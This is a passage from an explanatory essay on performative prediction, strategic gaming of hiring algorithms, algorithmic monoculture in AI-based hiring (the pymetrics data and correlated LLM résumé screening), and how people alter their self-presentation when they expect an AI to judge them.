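PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θ)

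In ordinary machine learning, the population is fixed. In the formula for performative risk, PR(θ), θ appears twice because the model determines both the predictions and the people they are tested on. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest possible PR(θ).

Retraining follows a simpler procedure. If θₜ is the model in use in round *t*, the next model is

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θₜ)

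When retraining returns the model already in use, the model is performatively stable, meaning that it fits the world it has helped to create.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that a stable model need not be optimal. The coin can represent a borrower, with *X* = 1 for a strong credit file and *X* = −1 for a weak one. The borrower repays with probability ½ + μ*X* + εθ*X*, where μ is how much the file matters by itself and ε is how strongly the score affects repayment. The model predicts a repayment probability of ½ + θ*X*. Under squared-error loss, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). The table shows what happens to borrowers with weak files if μ and ε are both 0.2. If the score had no effect, 30% of them would repay.

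| Model | θ | Predicted repayment, weak file | Actual repayment, weak file | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before anyone used scores | 0.20 | 30% | 26% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 25% | 25% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 17% | 23% | 0.183 |

The stable model's predictions are exactly right on average, but only because its low scores have pushed repayment down from 30% to 25%. An audit of the model's accuracy would miss this self-fulfilling prophecy. The optimal model is worse for these borrowers because its scores are even lower, below their actual repayment rate, and lead still more of them to default. Those extra defaults make the group as a whole easier to predict. The model is optimal only in minimizing prediction error, so a lender who cared about borrowers would have to include their welfare in the loss function.

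Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a stable model if a small change in the model causes only a small change in the population and the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards like a bowl). If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that standard learning methods become stable in a wider range of problems. Assessors and applicants therefore will not necessarily keep adjusting to each other indefinitely. However, as the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) points out, this theory makes assumptions about how smoothly people's features change but does not model what people want. It applies equally to a population that has learned new skills and to one that has learned to fake them.

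### Making study pay better than coaching

The theory that best supports the optimistic view distinguishes real improvement from gaming. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) cites the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who lists seven ways to prepare students for a test, from teaching more and working harder to coaching and cheating. Supporters of testing want only the first three. A scorer who sees only results cannot reward those three directly, but may be able to choose a rule that makes them the best use of a student's time.

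In the model, a person divides a fixed budget of effort *B* among *m* activities and spends *x*ⱼ on activity *j*. The scorer sees only features, such as a test result. Feature *i* has the value

*F*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(α₁ᵢ*x*₁ + α₂ᵢ*x*₂ + … + αₘᵢ*x*ₘ)

The number αⱼᵢ is how much a unit of effort on activity *j* contributes to feature *i*. The function *f*ᵢ always rises with effort but may rise more slowly as effort increases, since the tenth week of preparation usually helps less than the first. The scorer combines the features into a score, for example *H* = β₁*F*₁ + β₂*F*₂, where β₁ and β₂ are the weights on the two features.

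Kleinberg and Raghavan use the example of a student who can either study or cheat, but the same reasoning applies to a job applicant with a week to prepare. Suppose a week of study adds 2 points to both a written test and an interview, while a week of coaching in test technique adds 3 points to the test and nothing to the interview. If only the test counts, coaching earns more points, 3 to 2. If the employer adds the two results together, study earns more, 4 to 3, even though coaching still raises the test result more. Study remains the better choice as long as the test carries less than two-thirds of the total weight.

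Suppose someone also sells interview coaching, which adds 3 points a week to the interview alone. An applicant would need two-thirds of a week of each kind of coaching, or a week and a third in total, to match a week of study. Study is still the better use of time if the weights are about equal. But if each kind of coaching added 5 points a week, two-fifths of a week of each would match a week of study and leave a fifth of the week free, so no choice of weights could make study worthwhile.

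Kleinberg and Raghavan prove in general that this comparison determines whether a rule can encourage the desired effort. If people can replace that effort with less effort of other kinds without lowering any feature, no rule that rewards higher features can make them choose it. Otherwise, some simple weighted sum of the features can. A complicated AI model therefore has no advantage over a weighted sum in encouraging a particular kind of effort, even if it predicts much better.

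The result also helps explain why the law school ranking worked out so badly. The median LSAT score largely decided a school's rank, so schools were close to the case in which only the test counts, and using scholarships to attract high scorers was equivalent to coaching. Adding more measures would help only if no easy shortcut raised them all. Applicants may have such a shortcut if they can use one AI tool to polish a résumé, draft a cover letter and rehearse interview answers.

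### Whether one shared scorer invites more gaming

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Brian Hedden and Manish Raghavan argue that applicants can have reason to game hiring scorers even when each employer uses a different one. An applicant needs only one job, so they may do best by picking one employer and gaming its system. This argument answers the obvious fear about algorithmic monoculture, which is that sharing a scorer encourages gaming because the same tactics work on every employer that uses it. Hedden and Raghavan also find the usual complaints about exclusion and accuracy overstated.

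The original argument has no numbers, but a hypothetical example shows how it works. Ten employers use ten different scorers, each with a cut-off of 10, and an applicant would score 7.5 with all of them. A week of study adds 2 points to every score, which brings them all to 9.5 and earns no offers. A week of coaching aimed at one scorer adds 3 points to that score alone, which brings it to 10.5 and earns one offer, so a sensible applicant chooses coaching.

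Hedden and Raghavan suggest combining the ten scorers into one that gives every applicant the average of the ten scores. Study still adds 2 points to the average, but coaching aimed at one of the ten now adds only 0.3. An applicant who studies would average 9.5, still short of a cut-off of 10, but the cut-off would probably fall. Separate scorers give each applicant ten chances at a high score by luck, so employers with a fixed number of jobs must set a higher cut-off. If the new cut-off were 9, an applicant could pass by studying but not through coaching, which would raise their average only to 7.8.

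The example depends on where the applicant starts. One who began at 8 could reach 10 with all ten separate scorers by studying, and would have no reason to game one of them. The example also depends on the ten scorers measuring different things. If all ten were language models that gave higher scores to the same confident phrasing in a résumé, an hour of rewriting might raise all ten scores, and averaging them would not prevent this. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that a single test used by everyone would be worse still. The breadth of the evidence behind a score is what discourages gaming, and a shared scorer may draw on broader or narrower evidence than separate ones. It is also unclear whether anyone would build a shared scorer that uses broad evidence, since gathering ten employers' worth of evidence on every applicant costs money.

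The opposite complaint is that a shared scorer gives people too little control, because someone who does badly once cannot improve and try elsewhere. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a good shared scorer would respond to things people can change, such as education. They are right in the long run, but an applicant whose poor result stays in use for months, as it could at pymetrics, may need a job sooner.

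### When some people can adapt more cheaply

These models make demanding assumptions about the people involved. Hardt and colleagues assume that applicants know the rule and that the scorer knows how much money or effort responding takes. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the scorer knows how much each kind of effort raises each feature, and that people choose the best plan available to them. Neither set of assumptions fits a job applicant who never sees a score. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes some of these assumptions by modeling people who do not fully understand the rule and who want only to pass. Even so, a scorer that wants to encourage studying must tell people that studying will help. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that secrecy can also create inequality, because insiders learn how a system works and outsiders do not.

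The examples above also assume that everyone has equal means, and dropping this assumption weakens the optimistic view most. In the admissions example, a cut-off of 139 books made no mistakes because every family paid the same 0.05 a book. Suppose instead that a book costs a poor family 0.10 on the same scale and a rich family 0.025, because the same price matters more to the poor family. The poor family will buy at most 19 books and the rich family up to 79. The university now rejects poor applicants who started with 100 to 119 books and deserved a place, and it accepts rich ones who started with as few as 60. The right cut-off would be 119 for the poor and 179 for the rich, so no single cut-off works for both. Even among deserving applicants who get in, the cost is higher for the poor. A family that starts with 120 books needs 19 more, which costs a poor family 1.90 and a rich one less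 than 0.50.

Two papers from 2019 studied these problems: *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* by Lily Hu, Nicole Immorlica and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, and *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* by Smitha Milli and colleagues.

A rule that rewards study can also fail when some applicants have more money than others. Suppose an employer adds the test and interview scores together, so that a week of study raises the total by 4 points and a week of ordinary coaching raises it by 3. Most applicants will study. An applicant who can afford an expensive private tutor, whose coaching adds 5 points in a week, will choose coaching and outscore them without learning anything useful for the job.

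This advantage remains when institutions use separate scorers. Hedden and Raghavan imagine that half of all colleges accept only the SAT, an American admissions test, and the other half only its rival, the ACT. A student with the time and money to prepare for both can apply to every college, while others can apply to only half. If every college accepted either test, preparing for both would no longer give a student access to more colleges. Hedden and Raghavan also mention that the disadvantage can be reversed, since people without a job may have more time and more reason to prepare.

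Sometimes the easiest way for people to improve their score is to give up something they need. Kleinberg and Raghavan recount an argument by the political scientist Virginia Eubanks about tools that predict the risk of child neglect. If such a tool counts a family's use of food stamps or public housing against it, parents may avoid that help for fear of looking dangerous. A family that has never needed food stamps loses nothing by not using them.

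## Whether separate employers already rely on the same judge

Applicants gain more from adapting to a score when more decisions depend on it. Not adapting also becomes riskier, because someone who scores badly has fewer places left to try.

Separate employers can share a judge by using the same model, different models from one vendor, or models from different vendors that tend to agree. It is hard to tell from customer lists which of these is happening. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) reports that 700 companies used HireVue in 2021, including over 30% of the Fortune 100. That share roughly doubled within two years, and by May 2023 eight of the ten largest US federal agencies were also customers. But a vendor can build a separate model for each client, so two HireVue customers might still disagree about the same person, and researchers need the assessments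 themselves to find out whether they do.

### The fear of rejection everywhere

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* retells the story of Kyle Behm, from a 2016 book by the writer Cathy O'Neil. Employer after employer rejected Behm, who later learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm. It had apparently picked up signs of a mental health condition and marked him down for it. In 2022 the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman used the name "algorithmic leviathans" for the general worry that an arbitrary rejection, a setback when it comes from one employer, can keep a person out of work when it is repeated across a whole industry.

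*Picking on the Same Person* turned this fear into something researchers can measure. If employer 1 rejects a share *r*₁ of its applicants, employer 2 a share *r*₂ and so on up to employer *k*, the measure is

*H* = Pr[all *k* employers reject the same applicant] / (*r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₖ)

*H* is the observed rate of systemic rejection divided by the rate expected if the employers decided independently. Suppose three employers each reject half of their applicants. If they decided independently, 12.5% of people would get three rejections. If they all used one model with one cut-off, 50% would, and *H* would be 4.

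The paper's hypothesis was that *H* rises when decision-makers build their systems from the same components. In tests on three standard data sets, models that shared training data failed the same people more often. The results were mixed for models built on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks. Retraining only a thin final layer produced more uniform failures than retraining the whole model. Shared components therefore make systems more likely to fail the same people, but don't guarantee that they will.

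Human recruiters also agree with one another, sometimes because they share a prejudice, but prejudice varies between firms. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study of large US employers in which 21% of the firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions, so an applicant who faced bias at one firm had a fair chance of avoiding it at the next.

### Four years of verdicts from one vendor

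The best evidence on real hiring is the pymetrics data, which covers 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions. Every applicant had an identifying number, so Bommasani and colleagues could follow the same person across employers.

Pure monoculture, where separate employers use the same model, was rare. The researchers found 42 models that served positions at more than one company, and 142 pairs of employers that shared at least one model. Someone who applied to both employers in such a pair would get the same score twice while believing that the two companies had assessed them separately. Very few people applied to both employers in a pair.

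More often, employers used different models on the same evidence. Pymetrics reused game results for 330 days, so an applicant who was tired or confused when playing was judged on that performance in every application that used the results during that period. If several models gave similar weight to quick reactions, for example, slow reactions in that one session would count against the applicant in all of them.

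Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. If decisions were independent, each with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, about 3% of people would be rejected from all four positions and fewer than 2 in 10,000 from all ten. These estimates are rough because some positions were harder to pass than others. Bommasani and colleagues used each position's own rejection rate and still found more people rejected from every position they applied to than independence predicts, whatever the number of applications.

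The 4% figure represents only about 21 people who failed everywhere. About 84% of applicants applied only once, and just 522 applied to exactly ten positions. The result for four positions is more reliable because it is based on more than 35,000 people.

To see whether rejected applicants could have succeeded elsewhere, the researchers had pymetrics run a random sample of 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant passed with at least 52 models, though passing only meant that a recruiter might read the application. Because nobody applies for every job from warehouse work to investment analysis, the researchers then limited each person to plausible alternatives, meaning models that had scored other people who applied to the same positions. An applicant then needed 25 applications to bring the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

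Does the shared vendor explain the extra rejections? Bommasani and colleagues argue that it probably does, because they found no such excess in an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 applications from fictional people to 108 large US companies. Among fictional applicants with four applications, 28.9% heard from nobody, close to the 33.3% that independence predicts. (The rates are higher than at pymetrics because a call from an employer is harder to get than a pass on a screening test.)

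This comparison is weaker than it looks because real applicants differ in ability, whereas the economists designed their fictional applicants to be about equally attractive, to isolate the effects of race, age and similar traits. Even if 156 employers each used their own careful recruiters, the weakest applicants would fail everywhere more often than chance would predict, because the recruiters would all notice the same weaknesses, so consistent rejection doesn't prove error. The researchers had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the games predicted performance, so they couldn't tell how many of the people who failed everywhere deserved a job. A direct test would compare how the same real people fare at employers that share one vendor and at employers that use different vendors.

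### Racial disparities that disappear in the total

The evidence of racial disparities does not depend on that comparison. US regulators look more closely at a selection method when one group's pass rate is below four-fifths of the most successful group's and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. In earlier research, pymetrics pooled all its positions and found no gap that large. But US guidelines apply the test to each job separately, and when Bommasani and colleagues did so, they found gaps.

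| Group | Pass rate, all positions | Positions failing the four-fifths test | Share of the group's applications going to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

Overall pass rates can hide differences between groups for particular jobs. If a vendor passed only men for engineering jobs and only women for nursing jobs, men and women might still have identical pass rates overall. At pymetrics, nearly 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one position that failed the test for their group. If those positions had passed Black and Asian applicants at the rate of the most successful group, about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have gone forward.

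The company had tried to remove such gaps from each model before using it, and the games contained no names, photographs or addresses. The figures probably understate the number of affected people, since only about 40% of applicants gave their race and the researchers left out positions with too few who did. The figures do not establish illegal discrimination, which also depends on whether the test serves a business need and whether a fairer method could meet it. They also show how much the models differed, because a single model used everywhere would have put the same groups at a disadvantage in every job.

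All of this describes one vendor, pymetrics, which now belongs to Harver, according to *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* (General, 2026). The data end in December 2022, before employers began using LLMs to read applications on any scale. LLMs read résumés, which applicants can rewrite overnight, whereas the pymetrics games recorded behaviour that applicants could not easily change or repeat.

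### Whether different language models are different judges

An employer that worries about monoculture might choose a different LLM from its competitors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how much difference that makes. They looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models will agree whenever both are right. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each, pairs drawn from 71 models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with about 33% by chance. On a second set, with 349 models and usually more options, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

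Models from the same company agreed more in their mistakes on both sets. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them on different designs.

Kim and colleagues then had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions and compared a quarter of the ratings with human ratings. The models' departures from the human ratings were strongly correlated, at around 0.65 for a typical pair from different companies, where 1 would mean that they always erred together. Pairs from the same company were barely more correlated. Errors in the human ratings may account for part of this correlation. If a person rates one résumé too harshly, every model that rates it fairly will seem too generous. The multiple-choice results don't have this problem because the questions have known answers.

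The study also simulated a labour market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If all 20 used the same model, they would all interview the same people, leaving 75% of applicants without an interview. When each firm picked one of 20 models at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview. Restricting firms to one company's models, or to the latest model from each of five companies, raised that share somewhat, but it stayed far below 75%.

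Using different models therefore helps a great deal, but their decisions are still far from independent. As at pymetrics, some of the excluded 20% may have been weak candidates whom any sensible recruiter would have rejected. The models also dated from 2024 or earlier, and the study's finding suggests that better ones might agree more.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten newer models, each from a different provider in the United States, China, France or the United Arab Emirates. Each model read a job advertisement and two made-up career profiles, then chose one person to invite to interview. The researchers changed the name and graduation date on one profile to suggest a different race, gender or age, and repeated the choice 20 times for each version. With ten pairs of profiles for each of 76 occupations, every model made 121,600 choices.

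They ran each of the ten models both as a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and after post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and answer in ways people prefer. All ten base models passed over the same candidate in 5.6% of cases, compared with 17.3% for the post-trained models. Most of the increase seems to have occurred because post-training made the models better at matching skills and degrees to the job, so they more often agreed on the stronger candidate.

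Post-training also introduced a shared bias against older applicants. The post-trained models were 3.6% less likely to call them back than the base versions were, and eight of the ten moved in this direction. The share of applicants excluded by all ten models ranged from 12.2% for the least affected combination of race, gender and age to 21.7% for the most affected, and age accounted for most of the gap. This is the clearest sign in the LLM research that models from unrelated companies can share biases as well as sound judgments. However, the models were small enough to run on a single processor, and employers may be using much larger ones. Choosing between two people is also simpler than sorting thousands.

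Employers that use the same model may still get different results for the same applicant. *Humanless Resources* (2026), an investigation by the British campaign group Privacy International, found that recruitment software gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. Such noise makes systemic rejection less likely, since an applicant who scores badly at one employer may score better at the next. But that improvement would be luck, and the noise favours people who apply again without changing anything.

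### How a better algorithm can leave employers worse off

Employers might share a judge because it judges better than their own staff. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that all employers can end up with worse employees even when each is right to adopt a more accurate algorithm.

In their main model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use either its own recruiter or an algorithm available to both. The recruiters err independently, while the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking, including any mistakes. A coin toss decides which firm hires first, and the other hires the highest-ranked person left on its list.

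The effect appears in a small example that uses one of the paper's types of random ranking. Three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. A recruiter ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time.

 Both make small mistakes more often than large ones. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | Rival uses its own recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
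|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiter | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and each gets 1.236. Each would have got 1.241 if both had kept their recruiters, because a second recruiter assesses the remaining candidates afresh and sometimes picks a good one whom the first missed. With a shared ranking, the second firm just takes the next candidate on the list. In this example, the best candidate goes unhired 12.7% of the time under the algorithm and 11.6% under the two less accurate recruiters.

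The loss in this example is under half a percent. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples it is about 4%, and in another, with three firms, it is tiny (0.551 against 0.552). They also describe a kind of random error for which sharing an algorithm has no effect. The paradox also requires an algorithm that is only slightly better than the recruiters. If the algorithm in this example put the best candidate first 64% of the time, both firms would gain by sharing it. The AI interview scores predicted later employment at least twice as well as professional recruiters did, so they might well be accurate enough to avoid the problem.

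### What changes when there are many employers

Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, extended the analysis to a market with many firms and applicants, in which applicants also have preferences. Each applicant has a true value *v*, which firms see only with some error ε. Firms have fewer jobs than there are applicants, and every firm makes offers to people who score above a cut-off *c*, which settles at the level that just fills the jobs. An applicant takes the best offer. With one shared algorithm, a person gets a job if

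*v* + ε ≥ *c*

With *n* firms that judge independently, a person gets a job if the highest of *n* scores clears the cut-off:

max(*v* + ε₁, *v* + ε₂, …, *v* + εₙ) ≥ *c*

The cut-off is higher in the second case because everyone has more chances to be lucky. As the number of firms grows, luck evens out, since every applicant can expect a few flattering scores. The best applicants' highest scores then exceed everyone else's, so almost everyone who gets a job deserves it, even if each firm's judgment is poor. This result holds only if huge errors are very rare. Hedden and Raghavan point out that Peng and Garg later proved the opposite for errors that are occasionally enormous, because the highest score then depends almost entirely on luck.

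Applicants who clear the shared algorithm's cut-off clear it everywhere and can take their favourite job, while under independent judgment people often have to settle for a lower choice. For some good applicants, sharing raises both the chance of getting their first choice and the chance of getting nothing.

The model also predicts that people will send many applications when firms judge independently, because each one is a separate chance at a job. When firms share a judge, further applications add little, and applicants do better to work on raising their one score. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in a simulated market with 60 applicants and 30 jobs. When firms chose randomly and independently, someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to get a job as someone who sent one. When all the firms used the same LLM, that person was only about twice as likely.

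This is a point in favour of sharing, because people with more money can usually apply more widely. Peng and Garg cite figures from the Common Application, a form that many American colleges accept, showing that students who applied to 15 or more colleges were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school. Sharing does not remove the advantage of money, though, because wealthier families can still pay for help with the shared score.

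The simulation only partly supports the theory about the quality of the people hired. Among the markets that used LLMs, the one with a single shared model did worst at hiring the strongest candidates, as Peng and Garg would predict. But the market with the latest models did best. Those models agreed with one another more than a random mixture did, but their greater accuracy outweighed the lost variety.

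Hedden and Raghavan give further reasons to doubt that separate judges would do much better in practice. Real recruiters do not err independently, since many overrate attractive people and underrate those with foreign accents. A firm that notices good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks can profit by hiring them. The averaged scorer they suggest as a remedy for gaming could also be more accurate. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, it chose the best people because it used everyone's information at once. Separate rankings did almost as well, and an ordinary shared ranking did worst.

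### Whether more people go without a job

Hedden and Raghavan respond to the fear of systemic rejection by arguing that how many people go without a job depends on the number of jobs, not the number of algorithms.

Their smallest case has three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms with one job each. Firm 1 hires first. If nothing is known about the algorithms, every ranking is equally likely. When both firms use the same algorithm, C goes without a job in two of the six possible rankings, the ones that put C last (A, B, C and B, A, C).

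With two algorithms, each firm has six possible rankings, which makes 36 combinations. C can miss out in two ways:

- Firm 1 ranks A first, which happens in two of its rankings, and Firm 2 puts B above C, which happens in three of its rankings. That makes six combinations.
- Firm 1 ranks B first, again in two rankings, and Firm 2 puts A above C, again in three. That makes another six.

The total is 12 out of 36, which is also one third, so C is no safer with two judges. Two judges seem safer if we count only the cases in which both put C last, but C can also lose by being both firms' second choice. If Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, C, B and Firm 2 ranks them B, C, A, both firms fill their jobs and C has none.

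The same reasoning partly applies to groups. If every available algorithm puts some group at the very bottom, sharing one algorithm is certain to shut a group out, while using a mixture might not. If no algorithm is that biased, a shared one cannot shut out a whole group, but a mixture occasionally could by accident. Hedden and Raghavan add that a bias in one algorithm is easier to find and correct than a bias that emerges from many algorithms together.

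The argument about numbers holds as long as firms fill their jobs rather than reject everyone below a fixed cut-off. It is weaker where many firms compete for the same few people and some jobs go unfilled, as Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge. Neither the pymetrics data nor the LLM experiments can show how often jobs go unfilled, because they record who passed a screen, not who was hired.

### The part of the fear that survives

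Even when the number of jobs is fixed, who goes without work and for how long can vary. Ten months of unemployment do more harm when they fall on one person than when ten people are each out of work for a month, because long unemployment uses up savings, damages health and makes later employers wary. Hedden and Raghavan answer that accurate separate judges would also keep rejecting the same weak candidates. That is a fair reply when the rejections are correct, but when a shared judge is wrong, as it seems to have been about Kyle Behm, there is no second judge who might correct the mistake.

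Mistakes may also be harder to discover when employers share a judge. Employers learn how good a worker is only by hiring them, so if a ranking wrongly puts certain people last, nobody hires them and the mistake goes unnoticed. Hedden and Raghavan consider this the strongest objection to monoculture. They simulated 200 rounds of hiring from a pool of 100 candidates, in which firms always took the person who looked best and learned from the results. Firms that began with separate information made better hires over time than firms that began with the same information, and they learned more about who the best candidates were. Hires were better still when firms pooled all their separate information. The damage may be smaller in actual hiring, because firms can't all hire the top candidate and some must try people further down the list.

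Sharing a judge also changes what applicants can learn from rejections, and so how they should respond. Suppose employers reject strong applicants 40% of the time and weak ones 80% of the time, and an applicant starts out thinking they are equally likely to be either. After five independent rejections, they should put the chance that they are weak at 97%, and retraining makes sense. If all five came from one judge that gave the same verdict each time, they count as a single rejection, and the chance is only 67%. Applying to an employer that uses a different vendor might then be the better plan. Few applicants have good grounds for choosing between these plans, because employers seldom tell them which vendor scored their application.

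## What people change when they know an AI will judge them

When applicants don't know which vendor scored them or what raises its model's scores, many decide how to present themselves next time by guessing what a machine would score highly. Researchers can measure the effect of that guess by giving all participants the same task and varying only what they are told about the judge.

### Presenting oneself as more analytical

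*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with 13,342 participants in all. People who expected an AI to assess them presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than people who expected a human to.

In one of the studies, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college. The researchers told about half of them that an AI would assess how they approached a task and told the rest that a person would, but said nothing about the task. On a scale from 1 to 7, the people expecting an AI averaged 6.00 for an analytical approach and 4.20 for an intuitive one, while those expecting a human averaged 5.59 and 4.82. On each approach, the groups differed by a little under half a standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread of the answers (*d* = 0.44 and −0.43). If the answers follow a bell curve, a random person expecting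 an AI would give a more analytical answer than a random person expecting a human about 62% of the time.

The participants also rated how much weight they thought the assessor gave to analytical qualities, and the average was 5.79 for the AI and 4.19 for the human. To test whether this belief caused the change, Goergen and colleagues tried to alter it in one group. With a place in a research pool at stake, people ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The score was the sum of the ranks given to the analytical attributes, so a lower total means a more analytical self-description, and an even mix gives 18. The median was 19 for people expecting an algorithm and 20 for people expecting a person. A third group also expected an algorithm but first wrote down a reason why it might be able to focus on emotions and intuition. This brief exercise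 more than cancelled the effect, with a median of 21.

People were therefore responding to what they believed about the scorer, which may be false. The commercial tool that Avery and colleagues tested on recorded interviews scored communication, composure, dependability and adaptability, plus relationship-building for one of the three jobs. An applicant who played down their feel for other people to get a better score from that tool would have been hiding something that counted in their favor.

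There is also weaker evidence from real applications that people present themselves as more analytical to an AI. On the freelancing site Upwork, Goergen and colleagues advertised two identical jobs for an event planner, one with an AI assessor and one with a human. The 278 applicants rated themselves from strongly intuitive (1) to strongly analytical (7), averaging 4.41 for the AI and 4.02 for the human (*d* = 0.25). The researchers could not guarantee random assignment, so analytical freelancers may have been more willing to apply to the AI-assessed job. The question also asked applicants to describe themselves "to convince" the assessor, which most application forms do not do.

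### Whether the change affects who gets selected

Another of the experiments included people who expected no assessment. They averaged 5.42 on the analytical scale, compared with 5.60 for people expecting a human assessor and 5.85 for people expecting an AI. Expecting either kind of assessor led people to describe themselves as more analytical, but the increase was more than twice as large for an AI.

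Participants described themselves again at least four days later, some of them for a different assessor. Goergen and colleagues then imagined an employer that accepts anyone who scores above 6. With that cut-off, 27% of participants would get the job only if an AI assessed them.

This figure probably overstates the effect on real hiring. Few people answer a questionnaire identically twice, so some would cross the cut-off on a second attempt even with the same assessor. The result also depends on the cut-off being fixed. An employer that instead takes the ten most analytical applicants would choose differently only if some people adjusted their answers more than others.

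Some people seem to adjust more than others. In a representative sample of Americans, the effect was stronger among younger people. Applicants also differ in whether they suspect an AI is involved, at least until disclosure laws make employers tell them. One survey covered 1,421 real applicants who had taken game-based tests from the hiring company Equalture, which had not said who or what was assessing them. Applicants who more strongly suspected an algorithm reported adjusting their behaviour more, but the correlation was only 0.12.

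Many employers tell applicants that an AI does the early screening and a human makes the final decision. This arrangement reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. In a ranking experiment, the median total was 18 when only an AI assessed people, 19 when an AI and then a human did, and 20 when only a human did.

"We become what we believe AI wants to see," de Bellis said in the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025), adding that "our humanity is lost" in the process. The studies support the first remark as a description of how people fill in forms, but not the second, because a shift of around half a point on a seven-point scale is little evidence of how anyone thinks or behaves after applying.

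### Working for an AI judge

Changing a self-description takes almost no effort, so studies of self-descriptions may exaggerate how much people change when a task is harder. The captioning experiment by Almog and colleagues used real work. They paid 208 people in the United States $8 each to write captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 photographs of daily life, plus $1 for every caption in the top 30%. They told 105 of the workers that ChatGPT would decide the bonuses and the other 103 that a graduate student would.

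| | Expecting ChatGPT | Expecting a graduate student |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (characters) | 251 | 229 |
| Average time per caption (seconds) | 85 | 94 |
| Captions with pasted text | 20.1% | 10.4% |
| ChatGPT's average grade (out of 9) | 6.05 | 6.32 |
| Students' average grade (out of 9) | 5.07 | 4.97 |

Pasting nearly doubled when the judge was an AI. The researchers used it as their main sign that a worker had used an outside tool, such as a language model.

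It is less clear whether the work got worse. ChatGPT and three graduate students each graded every caption. ChatGPT gave higher grades to captions written for a human, while the students gave slightly higher grades to those written for ChatGPT. Much of the disagreement comes from length, because an extra 100 characters raised the students' grades by about one point and ChatGPT's by only half a point. When Almog and colleagues compared captions of equal length, both ChatGPT and the students gave lower grades to the ones written for ChatGPT, by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation. Those captions might still have satisfied an employer that cared more about detail than good writing.

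The workers may also have misjudged their human readers. Almog and colleagues suspect that the workers kept captions short for the students because they expected humans to value concision, but the students rewarded length more than ChatGPT did.

Pride may explain the lower quality. When asked how happy a high score made them, apart from the money, workers with a human judge averaged 4.41 out of 5 and those with ChatGPT averaged 4.09. Outside tools do not explain the lower quality, because the students gave pasted captions higher grades. A belief that one judge was more lenient does not explain it either, because the same share of captions won a bonus under each judge.

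The judge was GPT-4o in November 2024, and current models are much better at grading and writing captions. The grades ChatGPT gave, and the quality of what workers pasted from it, may therefore be a poor guide to the results of an experiment run today. The differences in length and effort depend on what people think of an AI judge, so a better model would change them only if it changed those opinions. Experience with AI may not be enough to do that. Goergen and colleagues found no reliable difference in their effect by people's knowledge of AI, attitudes towards it or daily use of it.

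### Responding to a secret formula

The freelancers in *The Invisible Cage* (Rahman, 2021) did not know what their scores depended on, unlike the caption writers, who knew they were being judged on interest, effort and accuracy. The research took more than three years and combined interviews, documents and observation as a registered user of a large online labour platform.

The platform had a good reason to keep its new scoring formula secret. Freelancers had found the old rating system easy to game, and nearly all of them had close to a perfect five stars, so the ratings no longer helped clients choose. *Opaque algorithms are creating an invisible cage for platform workers* (2021), Rahman's summary for the Marxist Sociology Blog, describes how the new formula affected freelancers. When a project ended, a freelancer's score might rise, fall or stay the same, sometimes with no sign that anything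 had gone wrong, and freelancers could not appeal.

Gaskell reports in *How We Respond To Being Judged By Algorithms At Work* that far fewer freelancers had the highest scores under the new formula. But clients gained only if the freelancers with high scores were also better at the work, and a wider spread of scores is not evidence that they were.

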